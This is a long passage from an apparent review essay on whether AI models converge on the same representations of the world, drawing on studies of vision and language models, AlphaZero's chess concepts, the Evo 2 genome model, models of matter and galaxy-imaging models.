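Of ChatGPT's 66 dimensions, 31 corresponded well to human ones (a correlation above 0.4), as did 42 of Gemini's. Dimensions for white, red, black and some shapes emerged from people's choices but not from either model's. Gemini lacked the colour dimensions even though it was given the pictures. The models made some finer distinctions than people did, such as separating fruit from vegetables.

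Both models had dimensions for food and grouped foods much as people do, even though what counts as food depends on human digestion. They presumably learned this from people. So we can't treat the number of dimensions that models share with people as the number that any capable learner would find.

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that models trained only to predict text develop concepts whose structure predicts people's judgements and resembles patterns of brain activity. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and found that larger models usually matched brain activity better. They take this as support for the Platonic hypothesis, since brains and models would both be representing the same world. However, one study in the review compared trained models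 with untrained ones of the same size and found that larger models had no advantage after it controlled for the number of dimensions.

Even if larger models do match human brains better, we can't tell why from the match alone, because the models learned from what people wrote. A model could come to resemble a human brain by learning more about the world or by learning more about people.

### One world or one set of records?

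A sceptic can accept that models are converging but argue that they are converging on the world at human scale, as people have recorded it, rather than on the structure of the world itself. Vision models learn about cars from pictures that people took, and language models learn about them from what people wrote. Much of this material comes from the same internet, so two training sets are more like two samples of one human culture than two separate environments. A model trained only on simulations of folding proteins might form quite different concepts.

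Defenders of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that pictures and text are very different projections of the world. If a vision model and a language model both place wrens near sparrows, the simplest explanation is that wrens really are like sparrows. People decide what to record, but they can't make unrelated things go together just by photographing them.

The umbrella example shows what each side gets right. Suppose people are ten times as likely to record an umbrella when it is open as when it is closed, whether in a photograph or in writing.

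| | Share of all moments | Share of recorded moments |
|---|---|---|
| Rain and umbrella | 4% | 27.6% |
| Umbrella only | 1% | 6.9% |
| Rain only | 6% | 4.1% |
| Neither | 89% | 61.4% |

A weather station that logged every moment would find rain and umbrellas together eight times as often as chance predicts. In the records, the figure is only about 2.5. The vision model and the language model will both learn 2.5, so they will agree perfectly. The defender is right that the connection is real, but the sceptic is also right that its strength in the records depends on human interests and that the models' agreement doesn't reveal the distortion.

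Testing models on more captioned photographs can't settle whether they are independent witnesses, because both sides expect models to agree about such photographs. Human choices shape the test items as well as the training data. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers need pictures paired with words, so they test only things that somebody chose to photograph and describe.

A more informative test would change the human filter and keep the world the same. Researchers could train two identical vision models without labels, one on photographs that a town's residents took and the other on pictures from cameras that fired at random times, places and heights. They would then compare both with a language model on randomly chosen test scenes, and repeat the comparison with larger models and more data. If the hypothesis is right, the random-camera model should become more similar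 to the language model as it becomes more capable, until it is about as similar as the residents' model. If models are mainly converging on human records, the random-camera model should remain less similar, even when it predicts what happens in the town just as well.

A lasting gap could also mean that the random pictures lacked necessary information, perhaps because few of them showed small objects clearly. Training a third model on random recordings from a different sensor, such as an infrared camera, would help to rule this out. If the two models trained on random data grew more like each other but no more like the language model, they would probably have found structure in the town that the residents' records distort or leave out.

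## What changes when architecture, objective or training data is varied alone?

Comparing a machine that learns from residents' photographs with one that learns from random ones would vary only the training data. A fuller experiment would have every learner observe the same world, but would also vary the sensor (say, a colour camera or a laser that measures distance), the objective (predicting what will happen next or putting objects where they belong) and the architecture (a *convolutional network* or a *transformer*). A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image, so the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together is built in. A transformer can compare any part of an image with any other and has to learn which comparisons matter.

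Combining two architectures, two objectives and two training datasets gives 8 learners, which form 28 pairs. The scores in the table are invented. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

| How the two learners differ | Number of pairs | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights only | Extra copies of each learner | 0.80 |
| Architecture only | 4 | 0.75 |
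| Objective only | 4 | 0.60 |
| Sensor only | 4 | 0.50 |
| Two of the three factors | 12 | 0.45 |
| All three factors | 4 | 0.35 |

The top row is the baseline, which compares networks that differ only in their *starting weights*, the random connection strengths a network has before training. This difference alone leaves the trained networks somewhat different, with an agreement of 0.80. Changing the architecture as well lowers agreement by 0.05, to 0.75, while changing the objective lowers it by 0.20 and changing the sensor by 0.30. Each of these figures is an average over four pairs, one for each combination of the other two factors. Comparing the four pairs can also show whether a factor's effect depends on the others, for example whether architecture matters with the laser but not with the camera.

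The four pairs in the bottom row give the best evidence about whether the world itself leads learners to agree. A transformer that predicts what its camera will see and a convolutional network that uses a laser sensor to move things differ in sensor, objective and architecture, so a shared design can't explain why they agree. Learners that differ in only one of these factors still share the other two, much as people from different cultures share nearly everything about their build.

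Training data is a fourth factor. If one person chose the scenes that all eight learners observed, that person's choices could explain some of the agreement. Repeating the design with a second set of scenes gives 16 learners and 120 pairs, only 8 of which differ in all four factors. None of the studies below runs the whole experiment, but each covers part of it.

### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

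Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) measured a baseline in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* by training ten copies of a convolutional network to sort small photographs into ten categories, changing only the starting weights. All ten reached 84 to 86 per cent accuracy. The researchers then showed each copy the same 1,000 test images and measured how far apart it represented each pair. In the final layer, the distances in one copy accounted for only 44 per cent of the variation in another's. For a second architecture, the figure was 71 per cent. Changing the starting weights made about as much difference as training on separate photographs of the same categories.

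The copies agreed much better about categories than about single images. When the researchers averaged the 100 images in each category and compared the ten averages, the shared variation rose from 44 to 88 per cent. Averages of randomly chosen images agreed less well, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. A more likely reason is that the objective requires a network to separate cats from lorries but doesn't determine which two cats it should represent as most alike.

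A low score between two architectures may have little to do with architecture. If one network of each kind shared 44 per cent of their variation, two networks of the same kind might share no more.

### What makes a network agree with people?

Most of the early work on the other factors compared networks with people rather than with one another. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared them using human choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Guessing would match the human choice a third of the time, and because people disagree with one another, no model could match it more than about 67 per cent of the time.

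Changing the objective while keeping the architecture fixed substantially changed how well networks matched people. Changing only the architecture made little difference, even though some of the networks were much better at recognising objects. Size made no difference either, but training data did. Networks trained on captioned images, or on large and varied collections, generally came closer to people than networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After the researchers adjusted these networks' representations to fit some of the human choices, the networks matched people on 60 to 61.5 per cent of new choices. They did well on food and animals but less well on things connected with sport or royalty.

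Comparisons with brain scans gave a similar result. *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell, 2021) compared 72 networks by how well they predicted activity in 16 regions of the human visual system. Even large differences in architecture had very little effect, while differences in task had clear effects. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to controlled comparisons among 224 models. Later researchers cite it among the studies in which data and objective often matter more than architecture.

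But networks that match people equally well needn't match each other. Two networks that each agree with people on half of the odd-one-out choices could agree with each other on all of them or on none. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (Yang, 2024) found that networks with the same architecture but different objectives and data predicted brain activity about equally well, yet organised their middle layers very differently. These studies show which factors make a machine more human-like, but that is only part of what the ideal experiment would measure.

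### Do the same models stay alike on different images?

In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) compared 64 vision models on 23 sets of images, including flowers, aircraft and medical slides. For each set, they measured how similarly each pair of models represented the images. They then tested whether the pairs that were most alike on one set were also most alike on another. The correlation averaged 0.76 across all pairs of image sets, so the pattern mostly carried over.

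How well the similarity between models carried over from one set of images to another depended mainly on the training objective, and less on architecture and size. The similarity was most stable among *self-supervised* models, which learn from images without labels, for example by learning that two crops of a photograph belong together. It was least stable when the comparison involved models trained to name objects. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that labels make a model represent the labelled categories well at the expense of everything else.

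The similarity between two models can be stable but low. The models most similar to one another were those trained on images with captions, whatever their architecture. It is hard to tell how much the captions contributed, because only those models were trained on the very largest datasets, and none of them was trained on ImageNet alone. Objective and data varied together, as they often do when researchers compare existing models instead of training their own.

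The study also tested whether models that perform well represent images similarly. They did on datasets limited to one kind of thing, such as flowers, but on ImageNet many pairs of models performed well while representing the images quite differently. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that varied photographs can be classified correctly in several ways, including by using clues from the background. If they are right, good performance makes models similar only when there are few ways to do the task well.

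### What has newer work found?

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained their own networks, so they could change the images and nothing else. They trained three copies of one self-supervised transformer on 10 million images each. One copy learned from photographs from sources such as Instagram and street views, another from satellite pictures, and the third from microscope images of cells. All three became more like the human brain during training, but the copy trained on ordinary photographs ended up closest to it, in both early and late visual areas. By contrast, making a network about fifty times larger raised its average brain-similarity score only from 0.096 to 0.107.

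The test pictures were also ordinary photographs, which gave the copy trained on ordinary photographs an advantage. The study shows that training images affect how closely a machine resembles people, but it doesn't report how similar the three copies were to one another, so it doesn't show how much of the structure they learned was shared.

*Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation* (Chen and Bonner, 2024) compares networks of varied construction to find which features recur across them. The journal version describes two controlled sets, one with 19 architectures trained on the same task and the other with one architecture trained on nine tasks. In both sets, most features appeared in only one network. The few that recurred across networks were also the ones that matched the human brain.

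Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, reduced each of 162 models to 50 features and scored each feature by how consistently it reappeared in the other models. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically gave scores of 0.84. People could make sense of nearly all the most widely shared features, which mostly grouped objects by kind, such as animals or food, but could make no sense of 78 per cent of the least shared ones. Models with more shared features were also better at predicting human choices and activity in monkeys' brains.

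Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor explains why features recur. The evidence is fairly good for architecture, since four types of architecture did not differ significantly among 64 models trained on the same photographs and labels. The evidence is weaker for the objective, because two families of objectives showed a large difference across ten self-supervised networks, but ten were too few for the result to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The type of task also had a clear effect among networks trained on single tasks.

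Architecture can matter more when experience is limited. *Computational origins of shape perception* (2025) compares transformers and convolutional networks that differed only in architecture. The transformers relied on varied views of objects to learn about shape, while the convolutional networks learned about it in nearly every condition, including those with few views. Their built-in assumption about neighbouring pixels partly substituted for the experience the transformers relied on. This may be why architecture seems unimportant in studies of models trained on millions of images. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) reports that transformers' apparent advantage in matching people disappeared when the researchers considered only recent networks.

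### Can two objectives teach the same thing?

Experiments on finished models can't show whether two objectives would still produce different representations with unlimited data. *From Plato to Aristotle* addresses this by ordering tests of agreement by strength. One test is stronger than another if any two models that pass it must also pass the other. Models that assign the same distance to every pair of items must also rank those distances in the same order, and models that rank them in the same order must choose the same nearest neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse. The tests form a lattice, an ordering in which some tests are neither stronger nor weaker than each other.

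The paper then asks which tests two independent models will reliably pass, given how someone trained them. One of its theorems concerns two learners that differ only in objective. Both are *contrastive*, meaning that they learn which items tend to occur together and represent those items as similar. The theorem assumes that:

- There is a fixed, finite set of items, with a true similarity *K* between any two, where *K* is 1 for an item and itself.
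- The chance that an item occurs with a particular partner is proportional to how common the partner is, multiplied by e^(K/t), where *t* is a constant.
- These products add up to the same total for every item, so no item has more than its share of likely partners.
- Each learner finds the best possible solution for its own objective.

As the data grow, a learner with a common objective called InfoNCE arrives at the true similarities. A learner with the "spectral" objective arrives at e^((K−1)/t) instead. If *D* is the true squared distance between two items, 2(1 − K), the spectral learner's squared distance is

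2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

Here are the results for three invented similarities when *t* is 0.5:

| | True similarity | InfoNCE learner's squared distance | Spectral learner's squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and wren | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Robin and salmon | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Robin and tractor | 0.1 | 1.80 | 1.67 |

Both learners put the pairs in the same order, so they agree about every nearest neighbour. But the squared distance from robin to tractor is nine times that from robin to wren for the InfoNCE learner, and less than five times for the spectral learner. More data won't remove this difference, because each learner has already reached the best solution for its objective. A researcher who compared only nearest neighbours would therefore miss the effect of changing the objective.

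Simulations that met the theorem's assumptions behaved as predicted, but only with a great deal of data. None of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the order of all the distances among eight items after about 270 million examples, but 94 did after about 17 billion. Real image networks did not behave as predicted. After training on 500,000 images, all 64 pairs of InfoNCE and spectral networks failed even the test of shared neighbours. Under the theorem's assumptions, stretching or squeezing one network's distances would remove the whole difference between the two. In the real networks, it removed a median of only 15 per cent of the difference left after a simple rescaling. So two objectives can in principle lead to the same relations, but real networks trained with them differed in ways the theorem leaves out.

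Another theorem in the paper, about *linear autoencoders*, helps explain why starting weights matter. A linear autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it, using only multiplication and addition. If one copy stretches its compressed representation, its output layer can undo the stretch, so two copies can produce identical reconstructions even when the distances between inputs differ in their representations. In simulations with plain training, no pair of copies passed the tests for shared distances or shared neighbours, even with unlimited data. With *weight decay*, a common penalty on large weights, copies agreed reliably once they had about 4,000 examples. The baseline in the ideal experiment therefore depends on training details as well as chance.

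### Do models agree because they find the same attributes?

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, offer an account of what models have in common when they do agree. They propose that every item has a few attributes, and that a model represents the item by adding up one direction for each attribute:

representation = sum of (weight × direction) + noise

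Only the list of attributes is the same for all models. The weights and directions depend on a model's architecture and training, and the noise depends on how much the model has learned about the item.

In this theory, two items are similar to a model if they share enough attributes. The proof requires that each item has few attributes, that the directions are nearly at right angles, that no attribute's weight is too large or too small, and that the noise is limited. An invented example shows why the weights matter. A robin is an animal, winged, small and red. A wren is an animal, winged, small and brown. A toy tractor is a vehicle, wheeled, plastic and red. Suppose colour makes up some fraction of each item's squared weights and the other three attributes divide the rest equally. Ignoring noise, the similarities are:

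| Colour's share of the squared weights | Robin and wren | Robin and toy tractor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Models with the weights in the top two rows produce different similarities between the items, but both place the robin closer to the wren than to the toy tractor. The bottom row weights colour so heavily that the robin's nearest neighbour is the toy tractor. An objective such as picking ripe fruit might produce weights like those in the bottom row. The theory can therefore explain why models with different objectives often have the same neighbours but not the same exact distances, and why a sufficiently one-sided objective would change the neighbours too.

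Bangachev and colleagues tested the idea with *sparse autoencoders*, programs that describe each representation using a few features from a long list. These features usually agreed more closely across models than the original representations did. They also found that language models agreed more about common words than rare ones, in a pattern that suggested noise falls with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word a hundred times as common has about a tenth of the noise.

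This supports the world explanation only in part. Word frequency depends on what people write about, so models may agree best about whatever interests people most. The theory also starts from a single list of attributes, without addressing whether every learner can detect them. A laser that measures only distance can't detect that the robin is red. Learners that can detect different attributes have different lists, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

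### Which factor matters most?

The studies appear to disagree about training data, partly because they measured different things and partly because they varied the data by different amounts.

| | What it measured | Architecture | Objective | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Match with people's choices | Little effect | Large effect | Large effect |
| Ciernik and colleagues | Whether similarity between models carries over to new images | Little effect | Largest effect | Little effect among large collections |
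| Raugel and colleagues | Match with human brains | Varied only in size, with a small effect | Not varied | Clear effect |
| Mahner and colleagues | Features shared with other models | No significant effect | Clear effect among single tasks | No significant effect among photograph collections |

Architecture has mattered least once models have plenty of data. The objective has usually mattered more. Training data clearly mattered when Raugel and colleagues replaced photographs with satellite or microscope images. It mattered much less when Mahner and colleagues compared two versions of ImageNet, or seven otherwise similar models trained on different collections of captioned web images.

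The largest gap in the evidence is that nearly all these models were trained and tested on images made by people for people to look at. A finding that training data has no effect may only mean that the collections of images were much alike. No study varied the sensor alone. Raugel and colleagues came closest, but satellite and microscope images differ in the scenes they show as well as in the instruments used. We can therefore learn a fair amount from the existing studies about pairs that differ only in architecture or objective, but almost nothing about pairs that differ in everything.

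### Do many tasks push learners together?

Huh and colleagues argued that models converge because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one. Counting the possible groupings in a small example shows how strong this pressure can be. Suppose there are eight objects, one for each combination of round or square, red or blue, and heavy or light. A learner has to sort them into groups and can use only an object's group to answer questions about it. There are 4,140 ways to group the eight objects.

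| What the learner has to report | Groupings that work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,140 |
| Shape | 225 |
| Shape and colour | 16 |
| Shape, colour and weight | 1 |

A learner that has to report shape can't group a round object with a square one, but it can divide the four round objects and the four square ones in 15 ways each, which gives 225 possible groupings. A learner with all three tasks has to keep every object separate, so any two such learners must agree.

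A learner with a narrow objective can discard any information the objective doesn't require. If learners also prefer as few groups as possible, one that reports only shape will sort objects into round and square, while one that reports only colour will sort them into red and blue. When shape and colour vary independently, knowing an object's group in one system gives no information about its group in the other. In this case a preference for simplicity, which Huh and colleagues expect to make learners more alike, removes everything their groupings might have had in common.

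Some evidence suggests that narrow training has this effect on real networks. Mahner and colleagues examined 25 networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. They scored how often each network's features recurred in other models. Networks trained on related tasks had average scores between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all the models in the study. Networks trained to remove noise from images scored lowest, and those trained to recognise objects scored highest. However, the 25 networks had learned from a different set of images than most of the other models, which may also have lowered their scores. Many of the other models had learned to recognise objects, so a network trained on that task would share more features with them.

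Mehrer's study supports the same conclusion. The copies were trained to separate ten categories, which did not determine how they arranged images within each category, and they became less alike as their performance improved with training. If the objective had also required them to report each animal's pose and the time of day, they might have agreed about those details too.

Adding tasks makes learners' categories more alike only if the tasks require new distinctions. A learner that already reports whether an object is round needs no new distinction to report whether it will roll, if all round objects roll and no others do. Similarly, in Berke's simulated creatures, two very different goals favoured accurate perception more than two similar ones did. Learners with many tasks can still have different categories if their tasks require different distinctions. A kitchen robot with a thousand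 tasks may need to know what is ripe, sharp or hot, while a machine that sorts scrap metal may need a thousand distinctions between alloys that look the same to a cook.

Captions may help models agree because describing a picture resembles doing many tasks at once. A caption might mention what an object is, what it is doing, where it is and what colour it is. This may be one reason the models trained on captioned images were so similar in the study by Ciernik and colleagues. But captions favour distinctions that people find worth putting into words. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge a similar bias in their own collection of models, most of which are suited to tasks that humans find useful. Two such models might agree because the world allows few workable ways to categorise it, or because people gave them the same tasks.

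## What do machines learn from instruments and data unlike ours?

Nearly all the networks compared so far learned from pictures or text that people made for one another. A few studies examine machines whose data, sensors or objectives are much further from human experience, though people still made some choices for each machine.

| Learner | What it learned from | What people still chose |
|---|---|---|
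| AlphaZero, a game-playing program | Chess games against itself | The rules of chess |
| Evo 2, a genome model | DNA sequences | Which organisms to sequence |
| Models of molecules and materials | Simulated atoms, chemical notation or protein sequences | Which substances to include, and how to simulate them |
| Models tested on galaxies | Mostly everyday photographs | The photographs, and what telescopes record |

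### Did AlphaZero find human chess concepts?

DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with random connection strengths and learns chess only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in the positions of the pieces and estimates which side will win and which moves are promising. A search program uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, and the network then learns from the moves the search selected and the results of the games. AlphaZero's training includes no human games, so it can't have copied its concepts from human players.

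McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested whether the network had arrived at human concepts anyway. They took some of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess program with hand-written rules for judging features such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), and added 116 more specific ones, such as forks and pins. For each concept they trained a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on new positions. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

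The probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position scored above 0.75 halfway through the network's twenty main layers. Another probe could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. Many concepts were easier to predict from the network's activity than from the raw board, so the network had partly calculated them. A second training run gave much the same results.

Other concepts were missing or hard to find. The probe for the number of pawns on the same colour squares as a player's bishop did poorly even at its best, and a few other probes scored close to zero throughout. These results may partly reflect limitations of the probes, because each could use only a small part of the network's activity, and information about pawns may be spread widely across it.

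This is some of the best evidence for the world explanation, if we count chess as part of the world. AlphaZero shares no senses, body or training data with people. We would expect it to represent threats of checkmate, since the rules make them decisive, but it also represents mobility and king safety, which aren't in the rules. On the other hand, people invented chess and kept playing it for centuries, presumably in part because they could grasp its patterns. A game chosen at random might have winning patterns that make no sense to us.

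### What can't a probe find?

A probe can find only the concept its designer was looking for. Suppose a network represents chess positions using ten independent features of equal strength, and what people call king safety is the sum of two of them. A probe for king safety would score a perfect 1, even though the network has no single feature for it and the probe captures only a tenth of the variation in the network's activity. The other nine-tenths could consist of concepts that no chess player has ever had. So even a long list of successful probes doesn't show that a machine's main categories are human ones.

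A probe can also detect a different concept that usually accompanies the intended one. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 positions where it was far too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's scoring rules can ignore an imminent capture because its search will account for it, but AlphaZero's network has to look slightly ahead. The probe had apparently found an evaluation that resembles Stockfish's in most positions but differs in the middle of an exchange.

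*Matrix factorisation* is one way to avoid starting from human concepts. It breaks a network's activity down into a few patterns that roughly add up to the original activity. The journal version of *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that several of these patterns made sense to people. But the bias towards human concepts can return when people interpret the patterns, because they will most easily recognise those that match concepts they already have. The same can happen with genome models. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes features that emerge from the model's activity, and its example is the α-helix, a coil in proteins that biologists already knew about.

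### Chess concepts that people lacked

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that people didn't already know. When AlphaZero searches a position, it selects one line of play and rejects others. The researchers looked for directions in the network's activity along which the selected line scored consistently higher or consistently lower than the rejected ones. Each such direction is a possible reason for choosing one plan over another, and it can be found without anyone naming it first.

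They then filtered these candidates in three ways:

1. They used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be ones it had learned late.
2. They checked whether a concept was teachable. An earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves studied some examples, and had to improve on new ones. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
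3. They checked whether a concept was new by asking whether the network's activity during AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than its activity during human games. This removed 27.1 per cent of the rest.

Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates survived the last two filters.

The third step also gives a rough idea of how much a list of human concepts could miss. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from human games. Even if every probe had worked perfectly, McGrath's 116 extra concepts could account for at most 116 of the 8,269 directions, or about 1.4 per cent. Counting directions exaggerates the gap, because a few of them may carry most of the useful information.

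Four grandmasters who had held world championship titles then tried to learn the new concepts. Each attempted about four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
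| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The total rose from 25 to 47 per cent. The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. With so few puzzles, luck could explain some of this. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may partly have learned to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept this possibility but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

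The new concepts were partly familiar. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had wanted to put it. The pawn move weakens Black's king enough that White can later give up a queen for a knight and a bishop. Chess players know all these ideas separately but rarely combine them like this.

The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), suggests that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant. Human players learn to bring the king to safety early, whereas AlphaZero sometimes leaves it exposed to gain space. One grandmaster solved a puzzle of this kind before the training but chose a different move from AlphaZero's in a similar puzzle afterwards. This fits the theory that models share a list of attributes but weight them differently. But the teaching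 filter removed any concept that a weaker player couldn't pick up from examples, so the study can't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people would never learn.

### Does a genome model contain the tree of life?

*Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2026) describes a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The model predicts the next letter in a sequence. Information about which organisms are related might improve its predictions, because relatives have similar DNA.

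In 2025 Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, looked for the evolutionary tree of bacteria inside Evo 2. The researchers represented each species as a point by averaging the model's activity over parts of the species' genome. The points lay on a curved surface, so they measured distances along the surface, as we measure the distance between two cities along the ground and not through the Earth. The more recently two species had diverged, the closer together their points tended to be.

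The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because related bacteria also resemble each other in much simpler ways, such as the proportion of their DNA made up of the letters G and C. Suppose two related species have 65 and 63 per cent, and another related pair has 40 and 38. Someone who knew nothing about evolution could pair the relatives correctly from these four numbers. Evo 2 might have arranged the bacteria by a collection of such statistics. Researchers could then recover the tree from the model's activity even if it never used ancestry to make a prediction.

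*Sequence Modeling Is Not Evolutionary Reasoning* reports that protein language models, which learn from protein sequences in a similar way, are good at filling in missing parts of a sequence but consistently fail to recover evolutionary trees. Phyla, a model that learned to reconstruct trees from 3,000 examples, did 13 per cent better at tree reconstruction than the next best model. The two findings may be compatible, since a whole genome contains more information than one family of proteins, and placing relatives near each other is easier than reconstructing every branch. But learning to predict sequences doesn't guarantee that a model will organise them by ancestry.

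People's choice of genomes could also affect what a model learns. Evo 2 learned from what Brixi et al. call a "highly curated genomic atlas". Wu (2026), in *Uncovering the Genomic Manifold via Scalable Learning from the Global Microbiome*, describes another model, GenomeOcean, which learned from DNA in environmental samples from around the world. Such samples include DNA from organisms nobody had singled out for study. GenomeOcean's representations still had a strong linear correspondence with Evo 2's, meaning that stretching and rotating one roughly gives the other. This makes it less likely that the choice of genomes explains what Evo 2 learned. But both models learned from DNA, so their agreement doesn't show that a learner with another source of information about bacteria would group them the same way.

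### When DNA confirms a folk category, and when it doesn't

DNA can also test human categories directly. The Iban of Sarawak, in Malaysian Borneo, distinguish two kinds of marang, a fruit tree related to the jackfruit. Mongabay's *Indigenous knowledge settles question of a Bornean tree species* (2022) describes *lumok* as a sturdy, widely cultivated tree with juicy fruit, and *pingan* as a slender forest tree with smaller and usually hairier fruit. The Dusun of neighbouring Sabah make the same distinction with different names. Botanists counted both as one species, although the Italian botanist Odoardo Beccari proposed a separate name for the wild tree more than a century ago.

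Gardner and colleagues (2022) found that the Iban and Dusun were right that the tree was two species (*Engagement with indigenous people preserves local knowledge and biodiversity alike*). The team compared DNA from trees in Borneo and from old herbarium specimens, and found that the two kinds were genetically similar but separate (AZoLifeSciences, *Borneans knew a tree was two different species, research shows*, 2022).

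DNA sequencing doesn't depend on seeing or tasting fruit, so a genetic result that matches the Iban's distinction is more informative than agreement from another human community would be. But the researchers were testing a distinction that people had already drawn. We can't infer from one success how often DNA would confirm such distinctions, or how many genetic divisions people have never noticed.

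DNA also breaks up familiar groups. Wilson and Kemp point out that, by ancestry, any group that includes both lizards and crocodiles should also include birds, because crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. Few people, however, would call a bird a reptile. A machine that classified organisms by ancestry alone could therefore distinguish *lumok* from *pingan* and still have no category of reptile that we would recognise.

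### Do models of matter converge?

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models, most of them models of molecules, materials or proteins. Some receive the positions of atoms in space, while others receive a line of chemical notation, such as "CCO" for ethanol. On a measure based on nearest neighbours, some pairs of models with these different inputs agreed about small molecules more closely than Huh and colleagues' vision and language models agreed about captioned pictures. Models of protein sequences and models of protein shapes agreed nearly twice as well as the best of those small-molecule pairs.

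The agreement about small molecules is less surprising than it sounds. Nearly all the molecules in the test were close to their most stable shape, which depends largely on which atoms are bonded to which. The notation shows these bonds, so both kinds of model received much the same information.

Among models that predict the energy of a material, the more accurate ones tended to be more similar to the most accurate one. The same was true for small molecules, except that MACE-OFF predicted their energies very well but represented them quite differently from other good models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that its solution works only for a narrow range of molecules, since another model did much better on a more varied test. This supports the idea that learners with narrow tasks can succeed without converging.

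On materials like those in their training data, weaker models tended to represent different information from one another, and models trained on the same data were most alike. But when models of materials were given large molecules unlike anything they had trained on, nearly all of them performed badly while representing almost the same information, and those with the same architecture were most alike.

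Learners can agree because they have all missed the same thing. Two people who know nothing about beetles may both sort them by size and colour, and so agree more than two specialists with rival theories. Agreement between unrelated peoples can arise in the same way, as when they lump small, dull creatures together. To tell whether agreement comes from shared knowledge or shared ignorance, researchers also have to check whether the learners can make accurate predictions.

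Even the accurate models may share some errors that come from people, because the energies they learned to predict were mostly calculated with density functional theory, which approximates quantum mechanics.

### Do models see the same galaxies?

*The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven families of models on images from several telescopes and on *spectra*, which record how much light a galaxy gives off at each wavelength. Only one of the image models had learned mainly from galaxies. The researchers used probes to predict three properties of 45,000 galaxies: redshift (a guide to distance), the total mass of their stars, and how fast they form new stars for their mass. Predictions were generally better with larger models.

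Models that did better on these properties also agreed more about which galaxies were nearest neighbours. This held between different sizes of one model, between models with different designs, and between representations of images and of spectra. Centred kernel alignment showed no clear trend in most of the tests, which fits Gröger and colleagues' proposal that only neighbourhoods converge.

To check whether the three properties contributed to the agreement, Borrell and colleagues deleted the corresponding directions from 21 pairs of models. Agreement fell in every pair, but didn't fall when they deleted random directions. This method could also help researchers find concepts people lack. If two accurate models still agree after researchers delete every property astronomers can name, whatever the models still share is a good place to look for a new concept.

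One family, DINOv3, didn't follow the trend. Its smaller models were trained to imitate a very large one. The bigger these models were, the more they resembled the large one and the less they resembled other families, even though they predicted the properties of galaxies at least as well. So models can improve without becoming more like models from other families.

People influenced these results in several ways. Most of the models had learned from everyday photographs, so the researchers converted three wavelength bands from each telescope, some infrared, into red, green and blue. They also chose galaxies bright enough to measure well.

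Telescope data can even show a connection that doesn't exist in the sky. Suppose half of all galaxies are massive and half are low-mass, and the massive ones are four times as bright. At twice the distance, any galaxy looks a quarter as bright. A telescope that can only just detect nearby low-mass galaxies will miss those twice as far away but still detect the massive ones. In its records, half of the nearby galaxies and all of the distant ones are massive, although the true proportion is the same everywhere.

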